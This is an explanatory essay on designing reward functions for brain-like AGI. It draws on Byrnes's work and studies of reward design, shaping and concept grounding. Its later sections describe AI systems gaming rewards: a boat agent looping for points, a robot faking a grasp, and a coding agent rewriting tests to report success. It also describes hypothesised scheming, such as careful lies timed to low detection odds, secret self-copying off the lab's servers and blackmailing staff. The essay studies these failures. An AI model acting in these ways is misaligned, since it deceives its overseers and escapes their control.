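In his own example, a supernatural being offers him a small bubble tea for his spouse if he presses a button that vaporizes a planet of peaceful aliens. He would refuse, even though nobody would ever know. He thinks he differs from a ruthless AGI because people can receive reward or punishment merely for what they are thinking, so hurting the aliens would feel bad even with nobody watching. No person has had superhuman abilities, though, and Marklund and colleagues' results are compatible with an agent of limited ability behaving well under a reward function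 that would be catastrophic in a stronger one.

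## How well people can write and read reward code

The pessimists' arguments concern agents far more capable than any that exist, but researchers have measured how well people write reward functions for today's much weaker agents. The results matter for Byrnes's approach because one of its main attractions is that reward code would be short and readable. Trained people can usually tell from such code what earns reward, but they are much worse at predicting what an agent will do after training on it.

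### Four numbers

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, to write a reward function for an agent in a small simulated grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry whenever it hasn't just eaten, can't eat while thirsty, and has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The designer wants it to be hungry for as few steps as possible. The reward function is very easy to read, since it consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

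One participant's reward function gave 1 at each step when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 when it was only hungry, −0.35 when it was only thirsty, and −1 when it was both. If the food is nine steps from the water, a round trip earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 on the way to the food, 10 for ten steps of eating, and −9 on the way back, when the agent is hungry and thirsty, for a total of 3.7 over 28 steps. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns about 28 × 0.3 = 8.4 in the same time. So the best policy under this reward function is to drink forever and never eat, though each reward value looks reasonable by itself.

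Most participants (83%) reasoned this way, asking how good each situation was rather than how the rewards would add up. Only about 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. The food and water could be in adjacent or opposite corners, and the reward function had to work for both. Of the submitted functions, 83% worked when the corners were adjacent but only 47% when they were opposite, so 53% of participants had written code whose best policy was sometimes wrong.

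Booth and colleagues also found that how well a reward function works depends heavily on the learning algorithm and its discount factor. They trained agents on 5,196 reward functions, changing only the discount factor, and ranked the functions by how well the agents did at each one. The rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Changing the algorithm had similar effects. One reward function scored 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with another.

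Of the 22 participants the researchers could assess, 15 had abandoned a reward function that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This criterion is easy to meet, since any one of several earlier attempts could count against a participant. The study also covered a single toy problem and gave each person an hour, so its percentages are weak evidence about professional teams. But the participants could train agents and watch the results, and their problem was much simpler than specifying how an AGI should treat people.

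### Predicting behavior from the code

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, tested reading more directly by showing 11 practitioners pairs of reward functions for the same grid environment and asking which would train the better agent. Participants who had only the code and some ranked examples of behavior chose correctly 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One wrote that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen".

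The same people chose correctly 93% of the time when they also saw an alignment score, which compares a person's ranking of sample behaviors with the reward function's ranking. Suppose a driving reward function gives a total of 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise crashes averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is higher than the reward for staying parked, but most people would rather leave the car parked. The four options (success, the risky driver, staying parked and a crash) make six pairs, and the two rankings disagree only on whether the risky driver is better than staying parked. With no ties, the score is the number of agreements minus disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, which here is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

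In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) then had 11 practitioners tune eight weights in the reward function for a simulated lunar lander. Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time if their designers had seen the score, and 20% if they hadn't. The groups had only six and five members and their results varied widely, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Even with the score, people adjusted the weights 44 times on average.

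A score like this can show designers that their reward code conflicts with judgments they have already made about behavior. That is useful for landing a spacecraft, but it would help less with an AGI whose most dangerous plans nobody had thought of, and so nobody had ranked.

### What driving researchers wrote

Reward functions written by professionals have similar flaws. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train self-driving cars and examined ten in detail. For nine of the ten, they could compare the total reward for staying parked with the total for driving halfway to the destination and crashing. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher total.

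They also calculated each reward function's break-even crash rate, above which staying parked scores better than driving. In the example above, that rate is one crash in six trips, because five successes earn 50 and one crash loses 50. Even for the strictest of the nine reward functions, the break-even rate was 2,000 times the team's rough estimate of the crash rate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply.

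Knox and colleagues found these flaws by arithmetic, without training any agents, which is good evidence for Byrnes's claim that readable code helps. Once somebody thinks of the right comparison, they can get a clear answer from the code. But the teams that wrote these functions could read them too, and the flaws remained. Only one of the ten papers described its reward function and training setup thoroughly, so Knox and colleagues had to write to the other researchers for the missing details.

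Some of the penalties are weak because a beginner may learn never to move if the penalty for crashing is too large. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better-trained driver, or raising the penalty gradually to its proper value as the driver improves. The underlying difficulty is that designers often use one number both to specify what they want and to help the agent learn it.

### Hints that don't change the goal

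Thirteen of the 19 driving papers used reward shaping to guide learning, for example by rewarding cars for staying near the center of the lane or penalizing lane changes. Hints like these can backfire, since a car that avoids changing lanes may fail to move away from an unpredictable pedestrian. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to add hints without changing which behavior is best.

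Suppose a robot has to go from a hall through a room to a charger. Reaching the charger earns 3 and ends the task, and the discount factor is 0.9. The direct route takes two steps and is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. An engineer then adds a reward of 1 for every step toward the charger, which makes the direct route worth 1 + 0.9 × (1 + 3) = 4.6. But the robot could step into the room, step back and repeat forever, earning 1 every second step. This loop is worth 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, or about 5.3, so the best policy is now never to charge.

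Ng, Harada and Russell's method starts by giving each situation a number called its potential, written Φ (phi), which expresses how promising it is. As Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, sets it out, the extra reward for moving from situation s to situation s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Let the room have a potential of 1, and the hall and charger 0. Entering the room now earns an extra 0.9, and leaving it in either direction costs 1. One loop back to the hall is worth 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. The direct route is worth 0.9 + 0.9 × (3 − 1) = 2.7, exactly as it was without hints.

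The trick works because a robot that gains potential by arriving somewhere loses it again by leaving, so the total effect depends only on where the robot started. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this is the only form of added reward for moving between situations that is guaranteed to preserve the best policies when designers know nothing more about the task.

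The guarantee covers only the best behavior, which a real agent may never learn. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that badly chosen potentials can slow learning indefinitely by sending an agent to explore the wrong places. Wiewiora proved that, for common learning algorithms, this kind of shaping is equivalent to adding the potentials to the agent's initial value estimates. Those initial estimates matter for an agent like the solar-cell maker, which can settle on whichever recipe it tries first. The theorem also assumes that designers already have a correct reward function, and researchers haven't agreed on one even for driving.

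### When the best reward isn't the goal

Even a designer who could write down the goal perfectly might do better to reward something else. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated the reward an agent learns from and the fitness by which its designer judges it. In their definition, the optimal reward function is

R* = the R that maximizes E[F(h)]

Here h is the agent's lifetime history when it learns from reward function R, F(h) is the fitness the designer assigns to that history, and E is the average over the environments the agent might face. This F is unrelated to the shaping reward above.

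Singh and colleagues tested this on a larger version of the hungry-thirsty grid, which Booth and colleagues later borrowed. Fitness was the number of steps the agent spent not hungry, whether or not it was thirsty. They tried 3,240 reward functions over lives of 75,000 steps. Rewarding the agent only for not being hungry worked very badly. The best function gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty but −0.01 for being hungry and not thirsty. The small extra penalty for thirst taught the agent to drink, which made eating possible. Only a narrow range of penalties worked well. If the penalty was too large, the agent spent so long keeping its thirst down that it ate too little.

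In another experiment, boxes contained food only in the second half of the agent's life. The best reward function made opening boxes slightly rewarding from the beginning, so the agent already knew how to open them when the food appeared. This supports Byrnes's view that an agent needs something like curiosity.

How much the best reward function differs from the goal depends on the learner. In Booth and colleagues' comparison of 107 reward functions, the one that rewarded only the goal, giving 1 when the agent was not hungry and 0 otherwise, did best with two newer algorithms. A very capable AGI might therefore need fewer hints in its reward function. But as long as hints are useful, a reviewer can't judge reward code by checking whether it resembles what the designers want. For example, a good reward function for producing a kind agent might reward company or praise instead of kindness itself.

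### Handing the job to a machine

Once designers have a fitness score, a computer can search for the reward function. Singh and colleagues tried every candidate on their list. In 2010, Niekum, Barto and Spector's *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* used a form of artificial evolution to search for rewards that helped agents learn better. Language models have since made such searches much more efficient because they can propose sensible code from a description of the task.

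The best-known system that uses a language model to write reward functions is Eureka, from 2023. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, describes one run on a simulated robot that had to press a button. A language model wrote eight reward functions. Eureka trained an agent on each one, kept the function whose agent did best, and told the model how each part of that reward had changed during training so it could improve the function. Of the first eight, the best produced an agent that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded. So the language model couldn't reliably predict what its code would do either, but Eureka could test eight versions and keep the best.

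According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, iteratively designed rewards typically far surpass those written by people. If this continues, few people will write reward code line by line, though they could still read it, since the results are usually short Python functions. But the same paper suggests that future models may output reward values directly, leaving no code to inspect.

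Automation still requires human judgment, because somebody has to choose the score that guides the search. Two of the paper's researchers watched the trained agents and rated how well they had done their tasks. Their ratings correlated strongly with the benchmark scores on simple arm movements (0.78) but only weakly for humanoid robots (0.26). Nine agents scored at least 75% on walking or crawling, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Two raters make a very small study, but a failure like hopping backward instead of walking is obvious even in a small sample.

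Byrnes's objection to Silver and Sutton's 100 adjustable weights also applies to reward functions written by language models. Most of these functions are weighted sums, and later rounds of search mainly adjust the weights. Tuning can find the best member of a family of reward functions, but that doesn't help if every member is bad. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes puts almost every reward function in the technical literature in one family, behavior-based rewards, which depend only on the agent's actions and the state of the world. He argues that all behavior-based rewards would eventually lead a powerful agent to scheme against its makers. If he is right, researchers need to find a better family before tuning can help.

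Tests can also mislead designers, as Byrnes warned about trial and error. In a harmless example from the hungry-thirsty study, many reward functions worked with the easy layout and failed with the hard one. Those designers could have checked the hard layout, but designers of an AGI couldn't check what it would do with a real chance to take power.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed an agent that allows for situations its designer overlooked. It treats its written reward function as evidence of what the designer wanted, given the situations the designer had in mind, and plans cautiously in new ones. Booth and colleagues' results support the premise that designers write reward functions for the cases they picture. The experiments didn't address whether such caution would hold in an agent that could outthink its designers.

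### The brain's reward code

Evolution is a partial counterexample to Byrnes's argument, because without understanding anything it found reward functions that sometimes produce kindness. But it tested them in the real world over hundreds of millions of years, and each failure usually killed one animal or its offspring. To use these reward functions, people would have to recover them from the brain.

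Researchers know only part of the brain's reward function. The mouse experiments described earlier identify cells that drive aggression, parenting, mating and the search for company, but they don't establish the rule those cells follow, including which signals they respond to, how strongly, and what reward they send to the learning subsystem. Programmers would need that rule to write the equivalent code. Researchers know much less about human compassion, guilt and pride. Byrnes has spent years on the problem and, in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, says he has some hypotheses that need much more work, especially maps of the brain's wiring and other experimental data. Research on the hypothalamus and brainstem can suggest which drives exist and where to look for them, but it can't yet supply a reward function for engineers to copy.

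A complete copy of the human drives would come with better evidence than any other reward code, because billions of people have already lived with them. However, those people all learned with human brains, and Booth and colleagues found that a reward function that works with one learner can fail with another. Byrnes's plan to borrow human drives therefore needs an AGI whose learning algorithm is close enough to the cortex's for the drives to have similar effects. The strengths of the drives may also need changing, since evolution set them for a learner with one body and one human lifetime. In Singh and colleagues' grid experiment, a thirst penalty worked only if its size suited the agent, and nobody knows whether the strength of compassion has to be matched as closely.

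## How reward code could refer to concepts the agent has learned

Suppose neuroscientists established that people feel good when they believe a friend is happy. A programmer giving an AGI the same drive might try to write "if a friend is happy, add 1 to the reward", but the program would contain nothing called "friend" or "happy". The programmer writes the reward function before the AGI learns its concepts from experience, and the AGI stores those concepts as unlabeled patterns in its world-model. A person or mechanism has to connect the code to the right patterns, a task known as grounding.

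*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024, last revised May 2026) describes the world-model as a vast store of entries with uninformative names such as "pattern 387294". Different regions of the cortex handle different kinds of data, so an engineer might be able to tell that one pattern concerns sounds and another concerns sights. But that isn't specific enough for a drive to be liked, which has to react differently to thoughts that contain the same kinds of data. For example, you may be thrilled if Jun tells you that Xiu thinks you're cute, but not care if he tells you that Fang does.

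### Ghosts and diamonds

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, described a more general version of the difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). People mostly care about things they infer, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, rather than the light reaching their eyes. Wentworth asks what these inferred things, which statisticians call latent variables, correspond to in the outside world or in another agent's world-model. Some correspond to nothing: a person might sincerely want ghosts to be happy, but there are no ghosts for an AI to make happy. Trees are an easier case because examining one tree tells you something about others, so even an AI with a very different world-model would probably notice the pattern.

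Wentworth's main example is an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in an obscure country, but the pictures don't show it, so people rank that world as highly as a peaceful one. If a picture of a news broadcast shows a mass grave, they rank the world low. The AI may conclude that people prefer an unreported genocide to a reported one. Asking people to rank the AI's proposed actions doesn't solve the problem, because they can't foresee every result. Some actions may not even fit into their world-models, just as genetic engineering wouldn't have fit into a premodern thinker's.

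Engineers writing reward code face a narrower problem, since they can choose which concept they want and then have to find it in one particular world-model. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, explains why this is hard even for a concept with an exact definition. A diamond is made of carbon atoms that are each bonded to four other carbon atoms. If an agent's world-model stored every carbon atom as the number 6, followed by a list of its neighbors, reward code could count the 6s with four 6s in their lists. But a learned world-model needn't store atoms this way, and the agent would rarely think in terms of atoms. When designing an airplane, for example, it would think about wings. So a programmer could know exactly what a diamond is and still be unable to find diamonds in the agent's model. "Person" and "honest" are even harder to find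 because nobody has an exact definition of either.

### The spider behind you

Byrnes thinks the brain has a solution, which he illustrates with spiders. The brainstem contains a circuit that reacts to the sight of a spider. It responds to simple patterns of shape and movement, so a centipede may set it off and a motionless, odd-looking venomous spider may not. Genes can build such a circuit but, as Turner argued about other learned concepts, they can't build one that detects your belief that a spider is behind you.

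In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes argues that the value function can fill the gap only temporarily. Once it has learned that visible spiders are bad, it will also rate the thought of a hidden spider as bad, because the two have a lot in common. Suppose it first rates a hidden spider at −0.6. The detector doesn't register the spider, so no punishment arrives, and nothing else bad follows. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update rule from the solar-cell laboratory moves the rating to −0.54 the first time and to about −0.07 after 20 times, so the agent learns that it can deal with a spider by closing its eyes.

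Some of the fear would survive if hidden spiders often crawled back into view, because the bad situation that followed would lower the estimate again. But the misery of a friend in another country may never lead to a sight or sound that an innate detector can pick up, in which case nothing would sustain concern for that friend.

Byrnes therefore proposes a second learned component, called a short-term predictor, between the world-model and the reward code. Whenever the spider detector fires, the predictor strengthens its link to the concepts active at that moment, such as the look of a spider or the word "spider". Later, those concepts can make the predictor fire when no spider is in view, which triggers the same brainstem reaction as the detector. The thought of a hidden spider now brings a real punishment. If that punishment is −0.6 each time, the value function's estimate of −0.6 is correct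 and does not change.

The predictor would have the same weakness as the value function if it kept learning when the detector did not fire. One protection is that its output triggers the reaction it predicts, so the prediction comes true. A mistaken fear could presumably confirm itself in the same way. The steering subsystem can also switch a predictor's learning on and off. An earlier version of the paper gave an example in which the predictor learned only while a person was paying attention to what was in view. When a spider appeared, an innate reflex pulled attention away from any daydream about Taylor Swift, so the brain learned to fear spiders and not her. Byrnes removed the example in May 2026, saying he had described it poorly and partly incorrectly, though he still thinks the brain solves that problem in a similar way.

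### From spiders to people

Byrnes believes people also have crude innate detectors for other people, which respond to faces, voices, ways of walking and soft touch. These detectors trigger what he calls the social attention reflex. A predictor trained on the reflex lets the mere thought of someone trigger it, just as the thought of a spider can trigger fear.

That signals to the steering subsystem that a thought concerns a person, but a sympathy drive also depends on whether the person is happy. For this, the brain can use its own feelings as labels, since the steering subsystem already has signals for its owner's pleasure, pain and physiological arousal (roughly, how alert and activated the body is). Another predictor learns which concepts in the cortex tend to be active at the same time as each signal. Byrnes compares this predictor to a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers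 train on a neural network's internal activity to find where the network represents something.

This predictor should learn only while people are paying attention to their own bodies. When you read a novel about an enraged hero, the concept of rage is active in your cortex, but you may feel only mildly annoyed. A predictor that learned from that moment would wrongly link the concept of rage to mild annoyance.

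Now suppose your friend Zoe walks in looking stressed, while you are calm. The reflex draws your attention to her and, for a fraction of a second, away from your own body. Your concepts of feelings settle on whatever best fits Zoe, so the concept of stress becomes active. The predictor responds as if you were stressed. Because the reflex is also active, the steering subsystem treats the signal as information about her. In simplified form, the reward that follows is

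r = f × a × p

where p is how much pleasure the other person seems to feel (negative for displeasure), f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and a is the arousal you feel on noticing them, which reflects how much is at stake. If Zoe's p is −0.5 and f is 1, her stress gives you a reward of −0.4 if she is a neighbor with an a of 0.8, and −1 if she is your boss with an a of 2.

This rule can produce motives that nobody wrote into it. Your reflex fires strongly when Zoe looks you in the eye or says your name, and she is probably thinking about you at that moment. Many of your rewards for her pleasure therefore arrive when she is pleased with you, so you learn to want her approval, although the rule contains no concept of approval. When a reader asked how the brainstem could recognize that Zoe wants your attention, Byrnes replied that it doesn't have to, because Zoe has learned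 from experience what makes people look up, such as speaking louder or waving.

But the method works only for feelings. Your cortex can work out that Zoe is looking at a saxophone, but the steering subsystem has no signal for saxophones, or for honesty, that could serve as a label. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes says his ideas for installing a goal directly work only for targets that are simple, concrete, immediately checkable or related to people's feelings. The truth-seeking AGI he favors would therefore have to reach honesty indirectly, starting from an innate dislike of confusion. He calls the plan convoluted and isn't sure how that dislike turns into pride in being truthful with others.

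### How much of this has evidence behind it

Byrnes says he is less confident in the later parts of his account. He treats the innate detectors and the predictors as settled, feels "pretty good" about his explanation of how attention controls learning, and describes the compassion circuit as speculative and oversimplified at best.

The case for innate detectors is strong, because nearly all animals mate with, fight, raise or huddle with members of their own species, and they couldn't do so without some inborn way of recognizing them. But Byrnes isn't sure which brainstem area handles the visual detectors, and he distrusts the methods of some papers on the subject. He guesses that the social attention reflex is somewhere in the hypothalamus. To find it, he suggests locating a face detector, then tracing where it sends its signals and testing each destination.

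The published abstract of Byrnes's paper cites neuroscience research on supervised learning in the amygdala, which supports the idea of predictors that learn from innate reactions. It is less clear whether concern for others would fade without those reactions. The University of Southern California's Dornsife college describes an experiment in which people came to care more about someone whose joy they had learned to associate with rewards for themselves. The effect was subtle, but it continued after the rewards stopped. This is some evidence against Byrnes's argument, since a purely learned concern should weaken once nothing rewards it. It doesn't refute him, because any social drives the participants were born with could have kept the concern going.

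According to a rival theory, empathy needs no special machinery. Your own happiness and someone else's are similar situations, so a brain that finds one motivating will tend to find the other motivating too. If this were right, engineers would have much less work to do to connect reward code to the agent's learned concepts. Byrnes argues in *Against empathy-by-default* that the two situations aren't very similar, and that brains often learn quite different feelings about situations that have something in common.

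Byrnes points to experiments on rats as possible evidence for his proposed mechanism for reading other people's feelings. In a 2015 study by Márquez and colleagues, rats helped other rats by choosing one arm of a T-shaped maze. In a 2014 study by Bartal and colleagues, rats released trapped rats, but only when they felt friendly toward them. Byrnes concedes that neither result requires his mechanism, since a happy rat might make a squeak that other rats find innately rewarding. His mechanism would also make an animal go out of its way to harm an enemy, and he hasn't found evidence on whether rats do this.

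If one circuit produces both compassion and the wish for approval, people with a lot of one should have a lot of the other, but Byrnes's impression is that they often don't. He suggests that someone whose reflex responds to eye contact but hardly at all to a distant voice would learn mainly to seek approval. He predicts that thrill-seekers and others who are slow to become aroused will tend to care more about status relative to compassion, but he hasn't checked. The step engineers would most want to copy thus depends largely on Byrnes's reasoning, and other mechanisms could explain the same behavior.

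### Three ways to do it in a machine

In his *Notes*, Byrnes lists three ways for engineers to connect reward code to an AGI's concepts of human emotions. All three would benefit from a detailed working model of human emotions and moods. Researchers have only pieces of one, and Byrnes isn't sure whether the pieces would be enough. He doesn't know how to get a full model soon, though he thinks a complete wiring map of a human brain might make it possible if researchers did an enormous amount of work to interpret it.

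Designers could copy the brain by giving the AGI emotions like ours and having a predictor learn which of the AGI's concepts go with them. Nobody would then have to label concepts by hand. But the AGI would recognize feelings in others by having had them itself, so it might need emotions its designers would prefer to leave out, such as spite.

Another option is to let the AGI learn about people by watching videos, then search its world-model for the concepts it has formed. An AGI that predicts what people do will need some concept of anger, and programmers could use interpretability tools to find that concept and label it. Byrnes leans toward this approach, but he worries that the AGI may eventually exploit errors in the labels if programmers keep updating its reactions from labeled examples. If they stop, the labels may go out of date as its concepts change. He also wonders whether his plan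 for an honest AGI needs a machine that feels human-like emotions, which would bring back the problem of unwanted emotions.

Finally, programmers could build the emotional part of the world-model by hand, much as some evolutionary psychologists think genes do in people. Byrnes suspects this doesn't make sense, because a list of emotions is useless until each emotion is linked to faces, tones of voice and situations, and the AGI has to learn those links. Arbital's diamond example shows another danger of fixing part of a world-model in advance. Suppose programmers who knew nothing of nuclear physics built a diamond-making agent that could only believe in universes made of simple, indivisible atoms. When it saw the results of quantum experiments, the simplest explanation open to it would be that a giant computer made of such atoms was simulating them. It would then try to make diamonds in the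 imaginary universe outside the computer.

Of the three approaches, interpretability is the closest to current practice, since researchers already train linear probes on language models. A probe learns from labeled examples and finds whatever internal pattern best matches the labels, which may not be the intended concept. If every happy person in the example videos is smiling, a probe for happiness may detect smiles instead, and it could mistake the rictus grin that Wentworth mentions for happiness. Its score on similar videos won't reveal the mistake.

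Language models are also an easier case than a brain-like AGI. A finished model's internal connections usually stay fixed while people use it, so a probe that works today will still work tomorrow. Its concepts come largely from text, so researchers can use words to look for them. A brain-like AGI would keep learning, and it might form many of its concepts from video before it learned any language. Even a very accurate probe for a language model would therefore be weak evidence that engineers could keep reward code connected to the right concepts in an AGI. Once a probe's output becomes a reward, the agent may also learn to fool the probe.

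Grounded concepts would have no effect unless the AGI used them when it encountered people. The only way Byrnes can think of to arrange this is to copy the brain's reflex, using ordinary machine-learning detectors for faces and speech. He would probably make it slightly rewarding for the AGI to pay attention to people. Watching videos could then teach it sympathy, but not a desire for approval, because the people in a video aren't reacting to it. It would also have to talk to live humans to learn that.

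### Who counts as a person

A drive to care about people depends on what the AGI treats as a person. If its concept of a person is too narrow, the AGI may be as indifferent to some humans as most humans are to bacteria, and if the concept is too broad, it may spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears instead of people. As a real-life example of too broad a concept, Byrnes cites Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tried to help the company's chatbot LaMDA because he thought it was sentient.

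*Social drives 1* describes several ways human sympathy can fail. The social attention reflex doesn't fire if you aren't paying attention to someone or see them as a kind of automaton. You may regard them as an enemy, in which case their suffering feels good, or as unimportant. Or you may wrongly think they are doing fine. Sympathy itself can cause some of these failures, because other people's suffering is unpleasant to think about. That gives you a reason to look away, or to persuade yourself that the victims deserve it or don't really feel it. An AGI with a copy of this drive would have the same incentive, and it might be better than we are at persuading itself of such things.

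Psychologists disagree about which of these failures matters most between groups. Giner-Sorolla, Martínez and colleagues, in *Emotions as constituents, predictors and outcomes of dehumanization*, explain that researchers have measured dehumanization by asking people which complex emotions members of another group can feel. They add that hostility can itself promote dehumanization. Enock, Tipper and Over (2021), in *Intergroup preference, not dehumanization, explains social biases in emotion attribution*, argue that people attribute emotions differently to different groups because they prefer their own. If they are right, a better person detector would do less to prevent cruelty than Byrnes's other proposal, permanently fixing the AGI's friend-or-enemy setting at "friend".

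Better detectors also can't settle cases where people disagree about who should count. Arbital gives the example of a chimpanzee, which has many of the parts of a human mind but lacks full language. Scientists could know everything about its brain and still disagree about how much to care about it. Similarly, an agent that wanted diamonds and then discovered neutrons would have to decide whether carbon-14, a heavier form of carbon, was acceptable.

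Byrnes's instinct is to tune an AGI's detectors to people and not to animals, and to rely on most people wanting animals treated well, at least when this requires no sacrifice. But the detectors would only determine whom the AGI cares about at first. Some people see bees as little machines until they read a persuasive blog post or their friends start to care about bees. Concern can shrink in the same way, so an AGI that kept learning might come to care less about humans.

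## Whether the agent learns to game the reward

The steering subsystem has signals for feelings but none for honesty, so engineers who want a truthful AGI would probably begin with something cruder, such as a penalty for lying. The program has no record of whether the agent lied, so it can't run "if the agent lied, subtract 10". An overseer could check the agent's statements, or engineers could train a classifier on examples of lies, but either way the code would be "if a lie is detected, subtract 10". The agent gets the same rewards whether the programmer meant to punish all lies or only detected ones.

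### When lying pays

Suppose an honest answer earns 0, a successful lie earns 1 and a detected lie costs 10. If p is the chance that the overseers detect a lie, the expected reward for lying is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−10) = 1 − 11p

The expected reward for lying is positive whenever p, the chance that overseers catch a lie, is below 1/11, or about 9%. A harsher penalty lowers that threshold but doesn't remove it. If the penalty for a detected lie is 100, the expected reward is 1 − 101p, which is still positive when p is below about 1%.

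Much also depends on whether the agent can distinguish risky lies from safe ones. Suppose overseers catch half of its clumsy lies and 2% of its careful ones. A clumsy lie then earns an average reward of 1 − 5.5 = −4.5, and a careful one earns 1 − 0.22 = 0.78. An agent that can't distinguish them, and tells both equally often, averages −1.86 per lie and learns not to lie. An agent that can distinguish them learns to tell only careful lies. The same penalty could therefore work on a weak agent and fail on one that was better at predicting people.

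In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes expects the agent to learn "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people", because people get annoyed at the moment they notice they were misled. The agent might learn "don't mislead people" first if that rule were simpler, but he doubts that it is, since the agent needs a model of what the other person believes to follow either rule.

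### Two early cases

Researchers saw specification gaming in simple agents years ago. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which gives points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored about 20% more than human players on average.

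In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots on human judgments instead of points. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the better one. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The robot had no concept of deceiving anyone, but the training reinforced whatever looked like a grasp to the judges.

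Watching the agents was enough to reveal both problems. *Reward Function Design* describes a more recent case, in which a software agent earns reward when its code passes a set of tests and can get full reward by replacing the tests with code that always reports success. Somebody who looked only at the test results would see nothing wrong.

### From small breaches to scheming

Byrnes (2025), in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, argues that the same weakness would make a brain-like AGI dangerous. By scheming he means pretending to be docile and cooperative while secretly looking for chances to escape control or do serious harm. An AI that behaved well all its life only because it never found such a chance would still count as scheming. In February 2025, in the much longer *Self-dialogue*, he wrote that he had long felt confused about whether a brain-like AGI would scheme.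 By July he was arguing that almost every reward function in the technical literature would eventually produce a schemer.

His claim covers two traditions of reward design, both of which use behavior-based rewards. People who train game-playing agents usually reward an outcome, such as winning, while people who train language models often reward whatever a second model, trained on examples of good and bad behavior, rates highly.

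Byrnes observes that reinforcement learning tends to produce agents that score highly. He imagines an AI in a laboratory that could secretly copy itself onto the internet, where the copy would gather money and power by any means available. This "friend on the outside" could help with almost any goal. If the AI's goal were to win video games, the copy could buy computing power for it. If the goal were to write a great scientific paper, the copy could run experiments and hire ghostwriters. If the goal were the reward signal itself, the copy could blackmail the laboratory's staff.

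Byrnes concedes that this argument isn't conclusive, because learning algorithms often miss the best strategy. He also describes how the agent could learn to game the reward gradually. No overseer catches every breach of the rules, especially the borderline ones, so training rewards "follow the rules unless you can get away with it" more consistently than "follow the rules". There is no sharp line between flattery and manipulation, or between failing to mention something awkward and covering one's tracks, so the agent could move from one to the other in small steps that are each rewarded.

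The first half of this argument is hard to dispute, since the rewards do fit the second rule better. It is less clear that an agent that has gotten away with small breaches would come to want something as extreme as launching coups. Byrnes compares it to a child who enjoys being high up on a play structure and then sincerely says he wants to climb the highest mountain in the world or go to outer space. Adults can easily stop him from going, but they could prevent the wish only by following him around and keeping him off every hill and tree. The comparison makes it plausible that a taste for small things can grow into a taste for large ones, but it doesn't support a word as strong as "doomed", because many children who like climbing don't want to go to space.

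### Traps, better overseers and short horizons

Developers could set up honeypots, which are fake opportunities to misbehave, and punish any agent that took one. Byrnes thinks developers should use honeypots to check an AI but shouldn't expect them to change what it wants. In his example, guards catch a prisoner trying to escape a few times and punish him harshly. Later, after a riot, the guards are dead, the front door is open, and a bus is waiting to take the prisoners to a country that won't send them back. The prisoner would leave, because the punishment didn't remove his wish to escape.

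The lying example shows how this could happen in an agent with a world-model. The world-model estimates the probability p that a lie is detected, and the value function rates a successful lie 1 and a detected one −10. Suppose the agent puts p at 5%, which makes a lie worth 0.45, so it lies and is caught in a trap. It might then raise p to 30% for similar situations, which makes a lie there worth −2.3, so it stops. The punishment changed its beliefs about where lies are safe, but the rating for a successful lie is still 1, so the agent will lie as soon as it is sure that nobody is checking.

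The prisoner wanted his freedom before anyone punished him, but a newly built agent starts with no such wish. If overseers caught it every time, it would never learn from a success that getting away with something is good. Byrnes's argument therefore requires some breaches to succeed during training, which he thinks is unavoidable.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, suggested in 2022 that developers use a reward function that gets smarter alongside the agent. Byrnes wasn't sure what Christiano had in mind, but guessed that AI assistants would help people catch sneaky behavior. He objected that the assistants wouldn't be perfect. A commenter, Rohin, replied that they needn't be, as long as the agent couldn't systematically exploit them. Rohin complained that Byrnes assumed the misbehaving AI had perfect abilities and every helpful AI was flawed. Rohin suggested that people could start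 with a human overseer, who wouldn't be scheming, and use each trustworthy assistant to help train the next.

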